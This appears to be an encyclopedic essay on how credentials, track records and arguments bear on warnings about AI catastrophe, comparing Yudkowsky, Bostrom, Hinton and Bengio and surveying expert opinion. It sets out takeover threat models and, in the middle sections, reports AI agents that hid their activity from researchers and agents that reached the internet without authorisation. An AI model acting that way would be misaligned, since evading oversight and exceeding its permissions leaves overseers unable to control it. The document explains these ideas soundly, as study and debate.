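# Academic credentials and self-taught voices in warnings about AI catastrophe

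## Who warns about AI catastrophe and what backs their authority

An AI catastrophe is an outcome in which advanced artificial intelligence kills or permanently disempowers most or all of humanity. Many writers call this danger existential risk. Those who warn of it argue that AI more capable than people could escape human control and cause this outcome. They include a man who never went to college, a philosopher who spent two decades at Oxford, and two of the computer scientists whose research made modern AI possible. Their arguments are much more alike than their credentials, the formal signs of competence that other people confer, such as a degree, a professorship or a prize.

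### Three kinds of speaker

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher, has no degree. The science journalist John Horgan writes in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* that he never attended college, and the Wikipedia article *Eliezer Yudkowsky* adds that he did not attend high school either. On his website, Yudkowsky says that he works outside the academic system and asks readers not to call him "Dr." According to *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a profile on LessWrong, a site he helped to start, he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2001. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* reports that the institute took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), after a conference in 2012. MIRI is a small charity funded mainly by individual donations.

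The Swedish-born philosopher Nick Bostrom has the most varied education of the four. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists a first degree from Gothenburg in philosophy, mathematics, logic and artificial intelligence, a master's from Stockholm in philosophy and physics, a master's thesis in computational neuroscience in London, and a doctorate in philosophy from the London School of Economics (2000). He lectured at Yale, came to Oxford on a postdoctoral fellowship in 2003, and was a professor there from 2008 to 2024. He also directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute until it closed in April 2024. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) was a bestseller.

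Geoffrey Hinton studied experimental psychology at Cambridge and received a doctorate in artificial intelligence from Edinburgh in 1978, according to his University of Toronto biography. He taught at Carnegie Mellon and then at Toronto, where he is now an emeritus professor, and he worked half-time for Google from 2013 to 2023. He helped introduce backpropagation, a procedure that adjusts a neural network's internal numbers to reduce its errors. His Toronto group's breakthroughs in deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, then transformed speech and image recognition. He holds the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, and won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024.

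Yoshua Bengio shared that Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun. In *Main titles and distinctions*, Bengio lists three degrees from McGill University in Montreal, the last a doctorate in computer science (1991). He joined the Université de Montréal in 1993 and founded Mila, a large academic institute for deep learning. According to LawZero's *Yoshua Bengio*, he decided in 2023 to devote the rest of his career to reducing catastrophic risks from AI and developing AI for everyone's benefit. That decision led to LawZero, a nonprofit founded in 2025.

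PauseAI's campaign page *The extinction risk of superintelligent AI* quotes three of them. Yudkowsky says, "If we go ahead on this everyone will die", Hinton says, "This is an existential risk", and Bengio says that "rogue AI may be dangerous for the whole of humanity". Yudkowsky's "will die" is a much stronger claim than Bengio's "may be dangerous", and breaking the argument into steps helps show where the speakers differ.

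### The argument in five steps

1. AI will come to surpass human ability in general, and not only at single tasks.
2. Training will give such an AI goals that nobody intended.
3. An AI with those goals could overpower people.
4. This is likely to happen within some period.
5. Preventing it deserves priority over other aims.

For step one, MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) argues that nothing makes AI progress stop at the human level. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, went from knowing nothing about the game to outplaying every human in three days. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. AI that improves AI might speed up progress further, and Yudkowsky explained to Horgan when it would. Suppose that an improvement of size δ makes a system clever enough to find another of size kδ. If k stays fixed below 1, the gains shrink and their total never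 exceeds δ/(1 − k), which is twice the first gain when k is one half. If k stays above 1 for long enough, each gain is larger than the last and the system far surpasses human ability. Yudkowsky conceded that nobody had a graph of progress towards the point where strong self-improvement begins, though he thought that point could not be far above the human level.

Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, denies this step in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026). He argues that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine or even whether one is possible, and that enlarging today's language models will not be nearly enough. He has a point that AlphaGo Zero is weak evidence about science or politics, since Go has fixed rules and a clear winner. But much of his objection concerns present methods, and somebody might still build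 such a machine with methods that haven't been invented yet.

Step two has two versions. Hinton's starts from ordinary instructions. In an interview that Ma (2026) describes in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, he imagined an AI told to reduce atmospheric carbon dioxide. A moderately intelligent system would conclude that the best way is to get rid of people, while a really smart one would recognize that nobody meant that. Hinton finds this only somewhat reassuring, because present systems put the assigned goal ahead of human well-being and derive their own subgoals in pursuing it, such as staying in operation. Bostrom had already made the general argument in an academic paper, "The Superintelligent Will" (2012), that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means, including survival and resources. The second version, MIRI's, goes further and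 holds that training can be expected to produce the wrong final goals.

*If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, published in the magazine The Argument, reviews *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares. The reviewer thinks most of the intelligent disagreement is about this second step. In the reviewer's view, the book barely defends a premise it depends on, that nobody can soon build a superintelligent AI without also giving it long-term goals. Companies might instead build a much better ChatGPT that answers questions and wants nothing. Training also makes some behaviour entirely reliable (an AI will add two and two correctly every time), and the reviewer finished the book as unsure as before whether people could shape an AI's wants safely.

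Hinton pointed to a real example, an attack in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hundreds of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, had been told to find out how to exploit a software flaw. They worked out how to collaborate and hid what they were doing from the researchers. The attack is fair evidence that AI agents can develop subgoals nobody intended, but weaker evidence that an AI would hold an unintended goal for years and organise everything else around it.

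The reviewer, a parent, accepts step three almost immediately. Small children cannot trap an adult in a room because they do not know what it would take, and human plans to contain a superintelligence look much the same. Yudkowsky and Soares argue instead from how easily a modern military would defeat a nineteenth-century army. Under either comparison, an AI might kill people without hating them, by using up the oxygen or giving off too much waste heat while doing something else. Hinton usually describes a milder outcome, in which a much smarter AI would often simply take control "because that's the way to get stuff done". Permanent loss of control also counts as a catastrophe, even if everyone lives.

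Those who warn of catastrophe differ on how likely it is and how soon it could happen. MIRI calls human extinction the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, and would be moderately surprised if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away. It quotes two estimates from Hinton, the most decorated person in the debate. One is a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years, and the other, from April 2024, puts the existential threat at "more than 50%". Only the first has a time limit, so the two do not strictly conflict, but they span a wide range. Hinton himself seems to consider the odds uncertain. *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence* (Wood, 2026) reports that he called the risk of losing control significant and said that experts are guessing at the odds. Other insiders name shorter periods.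 According to Newport, several employees of the AI company Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years.

Step five is a judgement about what matters and what to do. According to MIRI, Hinton and Bengio both signed a one-sentence statement from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety that puts the risk of extinction from AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". People who agree on that much want quite different policies. Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban on building superintelligence, enforced like nuclear treaties. Hinton told his interviewer that regulation should work like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes, and he wants independent evaluators to test models. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘We’re creating alien beings’* that Hinton also joined 400 scientists in October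 2026 in calling for a global body to contain AI.

The steps require different kinds of knowledge, and nobody has a degree in all of them. Machine learning bears most directly on the first two. The third involves security, biology and politics, the fourth forecasting, and the fifth ethics and public policy.

### What each credential certifies

People often run the signs of authority together under a word like "expert", although different judges hand them out for different things.

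| Sign of authority | What it certifies | Who does the certifying |
|---|---|---|
| Degree | The holder met a standard in one subject at one time | A university's examiners |
| Post | An employer judged the holder fit for a job | Hiring and promotion committees |
| Affiliation | The speaker belongs to an institution, whose standing may exceed the speaker's own | The institution, by taking the speaker in |
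| Prize | Some past work was outstanding | A jury, often from the same field |
| Publication record | Particular works passed review, and others cited them | Editors, reviewers and later authors |
| Track record | Earlier checkable claims came true or failed | Events, once somebody keeps count |

None of the first five certifies a forecast about human extinction. The Association for Computing Machinery gave Hinton, Bengio and LeCun the Turing Award for their work on deep learning, but LeCun has publicly dismissed the other two's warnings. Researchers who won the same prize for the same research therefore hold opposite positions. The prize does certify that all three understand how neural networks learn, which is relevant to steps one and two.

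A post at an institution its holder founded is better evidence of enterprise and fundraising than of any outside committee's opinion. This applies to Yudkowsky's position at MIRI, Bostrom's current one at the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, and Bengio's at LawZero. By contrast, other people had to choose Bengio for his chair at the Université de Montréal and Bostrom for his former one at Oxford.

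The contents of publication records vary just as much. Bengio counts 56 papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference that, by his account, accepted between 20% and 25% of submissions. Bostrom's list of some 200 publications includes articles in *Nature* and *Mind* as well as working papers, magazine pieces and reprints, so the total is weaker evidence of authority than the best entries. His work has more than 31,000 academic citations. Citations show that other scholars found a work worth discussing, even if they thought it was wrong.

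Yudkowsky, who is self-taught, has a small academic record. MIRI's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* lists his chapters in two anthologies, *The Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence* and *Global Catastrophic Risks*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom co-wrote the chapter in the first and co-edited the second. Both books were published by university presses, but anyone who treats Bostrom and Yudkowsky as wholly independent authorities is counting some of the same judgement twice.

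A track record is the only item in the table that a person with no degree can earn on the same terms as a Nobel laureate. It is also the only one that nobody issues, so someone has to collect the old claims and decide which were definite enough to check and how far back to go. Yudkowsky tells readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person whose opinions he does not share. In those years he planned for his institute to help create a superhuman AI. Prize winners are also criticized for their records. Constantin describes Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, attacking Hinton over his past predictions.

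### The rationalist community

Much of Yudkowsky's standing comes from the rationalist community, which the table leaves out. This community of writers and readers gathered around two blogs, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, in the late 2000s. Cato Unbound's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* describes the community's aim as developing "the art of human rationality" with mathematical models and findings from brain science. In practice, this meant drawing heavily on probability theory and psychological research on cognitive biases, the systematic errors in human judgement. The community's founding text is the Sequences, more than 300 blog posts by Yudkowsky on philosophy and science, which MIRI published as a book in 2015. The posts cover both artificial intelligence and reasoning, so readers who came for one subject also read about the other.

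Writers earn a reputation on LessWrong without any formal examination, through readers' comments, arguments and votes. Some of those readers know a lot, but they chose to be there, often because they already admired the founder's essays, so their approval is weaker evidence than the same approval from strangers. Academic reviewers have their own loyalties, but an outsider can at least look up what a doctorate required, whereas someone who has never read LessWrong can't easily judge what a high reputation there is worth.

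### Evidence and influence

Horgan writes in the introduction to his interview that Yudkowsky's essays "exude the arrogance of the autodidact", and calls this part of Yudkowsky's charm. The reviewer in The Argument refuses to discuss Yudkowsky as a person, arguing that when a book predicts everybody's death, the only thing worth asking is whether it is correct.

Two separate questions lie behind these reactions. The first is whether a speaker's degree, post or prize makes a warning more likely to be true than the same warning from someone without it. The second is whether people more readily believe, report or act on a warning because of who gives it. The answers can easily differ. A Nobel Prize in Physics might be weak evidence about the odds of extinction and still help its holder get a hearing at the US Capitol, where Hinton spoke at a briefing for senators in September 2026. A careful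 tally of someone's past forecasts might be excellent evidence but attract no interest.

MIRI's own text shows how hard it is in practice to separate using credentials as evidence from using them to hold attention. Its case that AI will not stop at the human level opens with Hinton, Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the AI company OpenAI. MIRI presents them as the three most cited living scientists in the field and as signatories of the extinction statement. The discussion of Go and transistors comes afterwards. A reader might reasonably take the names as a sign that the worry has survived expert scrutiny. But the names might also just keep the reader reading, which they would do equally well if the three scientists were wrong.

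## The case for relying on credentials

Nobody has time to check most of what they believe. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig lists beliefs he has no evidence for, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because of its carburettor. He can imagine checking any one of these beliefs, but not all of them.

Hardwig argues that a layperson can rationally believe something because they have good reason to think an expert has good reasons to believe it. He holds that this is so even when the layperson has not done the research, could not do it, cannot judge the expert's evidence and may not even understand it. Otherwise, he argues, people would become less rational as their society learned more.

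Scientists depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors that reported 47 sightings of a short-lived kind of particle. About 50 physicists spent some 50 person-years collecting the data, and many of the authors would not know how their colleagues had reached a given number in the paper. Hardwig concludes that being rational sometimes means refusing to think for oneself. In his view, laypeople may raise objections, but experts have to judge whether they are any good. He makes an exception for experts who are biased, lying or giving in to pressure from colleagues.

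Hardwig defines an expert as someone who has carried out long and systematic inquiry into the question. A doctorate is a convenient sign of such inquiry, provided it addressed the right question. Someone who spent 20 years on a subject without a degree in it could also qualify under his definition, though a layperson would find that harder to confirm.

### Thinking it through alone

Michael Huemer (2005), in *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?*, thinks it is often bad advice to tell students, as teachers routinely do, to weigh the arguments and make up their own minds. He imagines two instruments, one right 80% of the time and the other 60%. Anyone who could use only one would choose the more accurate one, and he argues that on a public controversy experts are more reliable than a layperson's own judgement. If the experts agree, a layperson who studies the arguments will either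 agree too, which gains nothing, or disagree and probably be wrong. If the experts are divided, Huemer recommends suspending judgement, because an amateur probably can't settle a question that experts can't.

He also gives the example of an undergraduate who has passed a course in critical thinking, studies a difficult problem in ethics and reports his conclusion. Few professors would adopt it on the student's word. If his method is too unreliable for them to trust the result, it is hard to see why the student should trust it himself.

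An obvious reply is to use both instruments. If they err independently and the claim starts out as likely to be true as false, they are right about 86% of the time when they agree, and the better one is right about 73% of the time when they conflict. The weaker reading should therefore change a person's confidence but never the answer. Huemer accepts that an ideal reasoner would gain from the extra information, but he fears that real people give their own impressions too much weight. That is a good reason not to overrule experts, but a much weaker reason to avoid reading them. Thomas Grundmann takes a stricter view in *Facing Epistemic Authorities*, arguing that laypeople should typically defer without using any of their own reasons about the subject.

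Huemer's definition of an expert includes having spent considerable time on the issue in question, which makes his argument hard to apply to AI catastrophe. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025), only 10.3% of them said the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest. Most of the others probably don't meet Huemer's definition on this question, however good they are at machine learning.

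### Peer review before action

Some critics of Yudkowsky and Bostrom argue that outsiders should not act on a claim this large until it has passed peer review, in which other specialists examine a paper before a journal accepts it. Without a rule like this, listeners would have to assess every amateur theory of doom themselves. A ban on building superintelligence would also be very expensive if the theory behind it were wrong. These critics add that a university makes students learn things they would not have chosen, whereas a self-taught person can skip whatever seems dull.

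Requiring peer review is a sensible first filter, but it is a weaker objection to the warning about AI catastrophe today than it was to Yudkowsky's early essays, because Bengio and colleagues published "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" in the journal *Science* in 2024. Reviewers cannot check a prediction that AI will escape human control in the 2030s the way they check a proof or an experiment. They can only judge whether the reasoning is competent. If the danger is only a few years away, a year of review would also use up much of the time left to prevent it.

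### Goldman's five tests

Before deferring to an expert, a person has to decide which expert to trust. Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls this the novice/expert problem, in which someone with no reliable opinions about a field must choose between two rival experts. He thinks that facts about the speakers can help. For example, a driver resting with closed eyes might believe a man who is describing the passing cars, but not after seeing that the man is blindfolded. Goldman proposes five kinds of evidence.

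He starts with the arguments that the experts exchange. Novices cannot check most technical premises, but they can notice when one side answers every point and the other does not. On AI catastrophe, both sides leave gaps, so a novice comparing their answers would find no clear winner. Yudkowsky and Soares barely defend their premise about long-term goals, as the reviewer for The Argument complained. Newport calls the idea of AI improving itself a "trope" that futurists have promoted since the 1960s, but the idea's age does not show that it is wrong.

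Agreement among other experts looks like a better test, but Goldman shows that it depends on how they came to agree. Suppose that a listener gives AI catastrophe a 10% chance, and that a certain scientist is three times as likely to issue a warning if the danger is real as if it is not. Hearing that warning should raise the listener's estimate to 25%. A second scientist, equally reliable and judging independently, should raise it to 50%. If the second scientist merely repeats whatever the first one says, the estimate should stay at 25%. Call the scientists X and Y and the claim H. Y's agreement adds something only if

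P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false).

Y must be more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong. A guru's devoted followers fail this condition, however many there are. David Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. When followers choose their leader with care, their choice is some evidence that the leader is reliable.

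Shared warnings about AI only partly meet Goldman's condition, because people who sign the same statement have often read the same papers and talked to each other. Julian Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, describes a more extreme case of this problem. He asked 241 AI models how likely an AI catastrophe was. Their mean answer was 10.2%, and 90% of them answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk warns that these judgements are not independent, since the models probably echo their training data, which includes published polls of experts. The 241 answers may therefore add almost nothing to those polls.

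Credentials belong to the third test, appraisal by people who certify experts. Examiners pass candidates who have mastered the methods and accept the facts that the examiners consider fundamental to the field, so in Goldman's view a credential is another kind of agreement. This test clearly favours Hinton and Bengio over Yudkowsky, but it does not establish who is right. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates of the risk, including 10–20% for Hinton, 20% for Bengio and less than 0.01% for LeCun, though not all the estimates use the same definition of disaster. Bengio's figure is more than 2,000 times that of LeCun, his fellow prizewinner.

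To show why interests matter, Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. In the AI debate, nearly everyone has an interest. Companies may benefit from talk of how powerful their products are, although an executive who mentions extinction also invites regulation. Yudkowsky and Bengio work at nonprofits whose purpose assumes that the danger is real. Hinton probably has the least conflict of interest, since he no longer works for Google and his warning reflects badly on his life's work.

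People who measure expert opinion face the same suspicion. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises the AI Impacts survey and discusses effective altruism, a movement that increasingly treats AI as an existential threat. AI Impacts answers that money for such surveys is easy to find, so its staff have little reason to please donors. That answer doesn't address personal conviction, which can also influence how people write questions.

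Goldman thinks that track records may be a novice's best evidence. Only someone who knows astronomy can say today whether an eclipse will be visible in Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to check. If enough of an expert's claims come true in this way, a novice can infer that the expert knows something about the subject. This test works poorly for human extinction because nobody would be left to check. A novice has to look at predictions about smaller events instead, and people with the best forecasting records have tended to give much lower odds of extinction than AI experts have.

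### Can a novice apply the tests?

In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024), published in the philosophy journal *Erkenntnis*, Neil Levy objects that a novice would need expertise to use Goldman's tests. Well-prepared climate sceptics can sound more fluent than climate scientists. Some reliance among experts is healthy (a biologist accepts evolutionary theory partly on trust), so judging whether they are independent enough requires knowing how much they ought to rely on each other. Each side in a long dispute accuses the other of bias, and each can usually produce people with excellent credentials. Levy also says that if track records were easy to read, people would already have used them to settle the dispute.

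On his account, people use the tests to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts universities and the Nobel committees will extend that trust to Hinton, while someone who has trusted LessWrong for years will extend it to Yudkowsky. Both may apply the tests conscientiously and feel that they have checked, but the tests will not correct their original trust if it was misplaced.

This is a strong objection to using the tests to choose between rival experts, and AI illustrates it well. But Levy grants that the tests filter out some unreliable testimony. He also allows that judging between two answers may take less expertise than producing one, since a judge can build on what the rivals agree on. Hinton and LeCun agree on much, including how neural networks learn.

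Novices can also assess some claims without deciding which expert is right. They don't need to know machine learning to see that three people with the same prize disagree, or that 20 co-authors of one paper have not made 20 separate discoveries. Those observations are enough to reject any claim that science has settled the matter, and to keep a listener from becoming too confident in either direction.

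### What AI researchers think

A survey counts the answers of ordinary and famous researchers equally. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), by Katja Grace, Julia Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the most recent AI Impacts survey with published results. The team wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part in October 2023. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 and said in October 2025 that the results were coming soon. The available answers therefore predate three years of very fast progress.

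Nearly everyone estimated the chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, assuming that AI comes to outperform people at every task. Each person also received, at random, one of three more direct questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which is close to what AI catastrophe means here.

| Event whose probability researchers estimated | Answers | Median | Share who said at least 10% |
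|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad long-run outcome, if AI outperforms people at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 51% |

The median in the last row is twice the median for extinction from AI advances in general. This is odd because losing control of AI is only one way those advances could cause extinction, so it cannot be the more likely outcome. Naming a mechanism may have made extinction easier to imagine. The doubling also exaggerates the difference in responses. The share of people who said at least 10% rose only from 47% to 51%, which was just enough to move the median from one round number to the next.

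Wording had a much larger effect on the dates researchers gave. As a group, they expected an even chance by 2047 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When asked about every occupation instead, they gave 2116. The two achievements are almost the same, so the 69-year gap suggests that many answers were rough impressions. Grace and colleagues caution that their respondents, though experts in AI research, may lack skill in forecasting.

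The answers behind the medians also varied widely. On the general question about extinction or disempowerment, the mean was 16.2%, and Kauk calculates that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. More senior researchers gave much the same estimates of extremely bad outcomes as junior ones, so deferring to seniority would do little to settle the question.

Only 15% of those invited took part, and worried researchers may have been more likely to respond. AI Impacts makes a good case that this does not explain the result. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and about 95% of people who answered one question reached the end. Among respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median was still 5%. Selection can matter, though. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median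 of about 50% among the audience at a Harvard event on the subject, who answered an adapted version of the question.

The result for people who had thought little about the subject is some evidence that AI Impacts did not poll only people who were already convinced. But it can also count against the survey, because it means that many of the answers came from people who had barely considered the question. Hardwig's reason for deferring to experts was their long and systematic inquiry, which those answers hardly reflect.

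A team at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Ananya Karanam writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the team sorted 3,718 answers by hand. Malicious use was the most common worry (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk accounted for 3.4%. A separate category for keeping AI under control and in line with human values accounted for 4.0%, and some of those answers may express much the same fear. AI Impacts reports that a survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, apparently this one, had a response rate of only 4%.

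Karanam concludes that most AI researchers are not preoccupied with extinction. That seems right, but it doesn't mean they consider the risk negligible. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about fake videos, which are already here. The AI Impacts respondents had similar priorities, and 86% said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. Asking researchers for a probability makes them consider a danger they might not mention when asked for their biggest worry.

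Someone who simply deferred to the AI Impacts respondents would put the risk at around 5% or 10%, with very little confidence in the number. They would reject Yudkowsky's estimate, which *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives as above 95%, because it lies far outside the middle 90% of answers. LeCun's figure is inside that range, at the very bottom.

Hardwig and Huemer would both tell a layperson to suspend judgement when experts are this divided. Hardwig adds that a person who cannot will have to reach a belief on some nonrational basis. But a government that suspends judgement still has to decide whether to regulate. Doing nothing makes sense only if the risk is small enough to ignore, and a 5% chance of extinction would be too large.

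### The disagreement of September 2026

Two public statements in September 2026 show that people with strong credentials still disagree widely. On September 10, the computer scientist Newport published a response to the Anthropic employees' warning in which he dismissed superintelligence. He argued that many key technical innovations are still missing, and that the companies avoid this problem by claiming their models will find the innovations themselves.

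On September 28, more than 20 researchers published a warning through a programme at the University of Cambridge. They included Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, all writing in a personal capacity (Alina Maria Stan, *The window for action may close*, 2026). They argued that AI systems that automate AI research could set off an "intelligence explosion", compressing years of progress into months or less. Society might then fail to adapt in time, checks on power might weaken, and people might lose control of AI, which at the extreme could lead to human extinction.

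The researchers supported this with figures from Anthropic. AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development that AI did with only light human supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. Some tentative extrapolations suggested that AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028.

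These numbers suggest that AI has begun to do some of the work that Newport doubts it can do. They do not refute him, since a system could write most of a company's code and still not come up with the ideas he thinks are missing. They also come from a company with an interest in making its models appear capable. Newport wrote his article 18 days before the warning appeared, so he was not replying to it.

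Both sides also discuss the attack on Hugging Face in July. The Cambridge paper cites it in its warning and notes that about 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents had reached the internet without authorisation. Newport blames the people who ran the experiment. He says they took a common technology, added dangerous features, removed restrictions and failed to contain it properly because they were desperate to do well on a hacking test. Both accounts could be true, since careless people can lose control of a system that more careful people would have contained.

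Credentials favour the warning, but less than the number of names suggests. Hinton and Bengio have a much stronger record in neural networks than Newport, and there are more than 20 authors on their side. But those authors produced one joint document, some of them work for the companies concerned, and LeCun's record in the field is comparable to Hinton's and Bengio's. The two sides differ less on policy than in their forecasts. The Cambridge authors want governments to prepare now. Newport expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk", but he also wants somebody to intervene because he does not trust the companies to reform themselves.

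## The case for judging the argument instead of the speaker

The Cambridge warning and Newport's article both give reasons that anyone can read. It is unclear how much the authors' names should still count once a reader has done so. Yudkowsky argued in a 2007 blog essay, "Argument Screens Off Authority", that names should count for very little if the reader understands the reasons.

### The geologist and the sprinkler

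Yudkowsky imagines a listener, Arthur, who hears two surprising statements about rocks. One comes from Barry, a famous geologist, and the other from Charles, a 14-year-old with a long arrest record and occasional psychotic episodes. Neither explains his reasoning. Arthur gives Barry's statement a 90% chance of being true and Charles's 10%. He then hears two surprising statements about physics, one from David and one from Ernie. David gives a detailed explanation with references, while Ernie's explanation contains several leaps of faith, and both say this is the best explanation they can give. Arthur gives David's statement a 90% chance and Ernie's 10%.

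Authority and argument, which look equally powerful so far, have different effects once Arthur learns more. If Barry and Charles both go on to make full and equally good technical cases, with references that check out, Barry keeps at most a minor advantage. David keeps his large advantage if he and Ernie turn out to have the same credentials, whether both are physicists or both are clowns. Credentials do little for a bad argument that the speaker admits is his best, while a good argument can make up for their absence.

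To explain the difference, Yudkowsky uses a garden sprinkler. It runs for ten minutes at a time, and the pavement is slippery from one minute after it starts until just after it stops. If the sprinkler is on, there is a 90% chance that the pavement is slippery. The sprinkler runs for 10% of the night, so someone who knows only that it is night should say 9%. Someone who knows both facts should say 90%, and not some average of the two, because night affects the pavement only by making it more likely that the sprinkler is running:

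P(slippery | night, sprinkler on) = P(slippery | sprinkler on).

The sprinkler "screens off" the night, which means that anyone who knows about the sprinkler learns nothing more about the pavement from the time of day. Yudkowsky thinks that truth, argument and expert belief form a similar chain. If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and experts come across those arguments and change their minds. A person who hears only that an expert believes something can infer that good arguments probably exist, and so that the claim is probably true. A person who already has the argument does not need the detour:

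P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument).

A small part of the AI debate can be judged without considering who is speaking. For example, Yudkowsky points out that if each of an AI's self-improvements yields a fixed fraction of the previous gain, the total gain is limited. Anyone who has checked the algebra learns nothing more about it from Hinton's Nobel Prize or Yudkowsky's lack of a degree. But nobody can work out on paper whether the gains will shrink or grow in real AI research, and people who have spent decades training neural networks may well be better at judging that.

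### What happens when listeners make mistakes

Yudkowsky says his equation holds only if the listener knows enough to follow the argument. Otherwise, a technical explanation merely sounds impressive. He also concedes that nobody can stop relying on authority altogether, because a better authority is more likely to know about counterevidence the argument left out, and judging a single step may take intuitions that come from thirty years of experience. If he and E. T. Jaynes, a physicist who wrote about probability, made the same statement about probability, Yudkowsky thinks Jaynes would deserve slightly more belief. He adds that he once found a small error in one of Jaynes's books, "because algebra trumps authority".

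Robin Hanson, an economist who wrote for Overcoming Bias alongside Yudkowsky, commented that these conditions are rare. He wrote that only a few technical fields produce full cases with references for audiences able to follow them, and even there speakers often present a small fraction of what convinced them. Another commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky's chain uses "argument" to mean both the reasons that persuaded the expert and the reasons the expert gives. If Hinton's worry rests partly on decades of watching neural networks learn, someone who has read all his interviews still hasn't seen everything behind his opinion, so his opinion remains evidence.

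When listeners misjudge arguments, the speaker's authority quickly becomes relevant again. Suppose a surprising claim has a 90% chance of being true if the argument for it is sound and a 10% chance if it is flawed, whoever makes it. An expert's arguments are sound 80% of the time and an amateur's 20%. Before hearing any argument, a listener should give the expert's claim a 74% chance of being true (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) and the amateur's 26%. The listener then reads the argument and judges whether it is sound, but is sometimes wrong.

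| How often the listener misjudges arguments | Expert's claim, if the argument seems sound | Amateur's claim, if the argument seems sound | Expert's claim, if the argument seems flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| 10% of the time | 88% | 65% | 35% |
| 20% of the time | 85% | 50% | 50% |
| 25% of the time | 84% | 44% | 56% |
| 50% of the time | 74% | 26% | 74% |

A listener who never misjudges an argument can ignore who is speaking, as Yudkowsky's equation requires. If the listener misjudges one argument in ten, almost half of the original gap in credibility between expert and amateur remains. At one in five, an expert whose argument seems flawed is as credible as an amateur whose argument seems sound. A listener who errs more often than that should side with the expert even when the amateur seems to have won the debate. In this example, a listener should prefer the amateur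 only if he judges arguments correctly more often than the expert makes sound ones.

But hardly anybody knows their own error rate. The commenter who answered Hanson thought that people generally trust authority too much, but made an exception for global warming, because so many observations bear on it that a layperson who tries to check them all will do even worse than one who tries to choose whom to trust. The case for AI catastrophe is much shorter, so a patient layperson can read most of it. But it is short partly because there is less data, and a reader who misjudges a step may never find a fact that exposes the mistake.

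### The missing PhD

Yudkowsky also doubts that people who object to his lack of a PhD are giving their real reason. In *Is That Your True Rejection?* (2008), he writes that some people answered his ideas about superintelligence by pointing out that he had no doctorate, and others advised him to get one so that people would listen. He thinks this is a bad reason to get a PhD. In his view, strangers usually reject such ideas at once because the ideas resemble science fiction or a doomsday cult. That first reaction is their "true rejection," and they find the missing degree afterwards, when somebody asks them why and they look for a respectable reason.

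He has some evidence for this, since he also had no PhD when he wrote about human rationality, and the same objection did not come up there. He predicts that a doctorate would only lead critics to ask for more. They would say that plenty of people have PhDs and tell him to come back with tenure at a major university, although nobody believes Harvard professors who say strange things. He guesses that credentials alone start to override a stranger's first impression "somewhere around the Nobel Laureate level". Hinton's warnings have since made that guess easier to test.

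Yudkowsky's main example is Eric Drexler, who proposed a form of nanotechnology and was also told to come back with technical details and a PhD. Drexler spent six years working out the details, received a doctorate for them under Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, and published the book *Nanosystems*. Yudkowsky never heard that the people who had asked for the PhD changed their minds.

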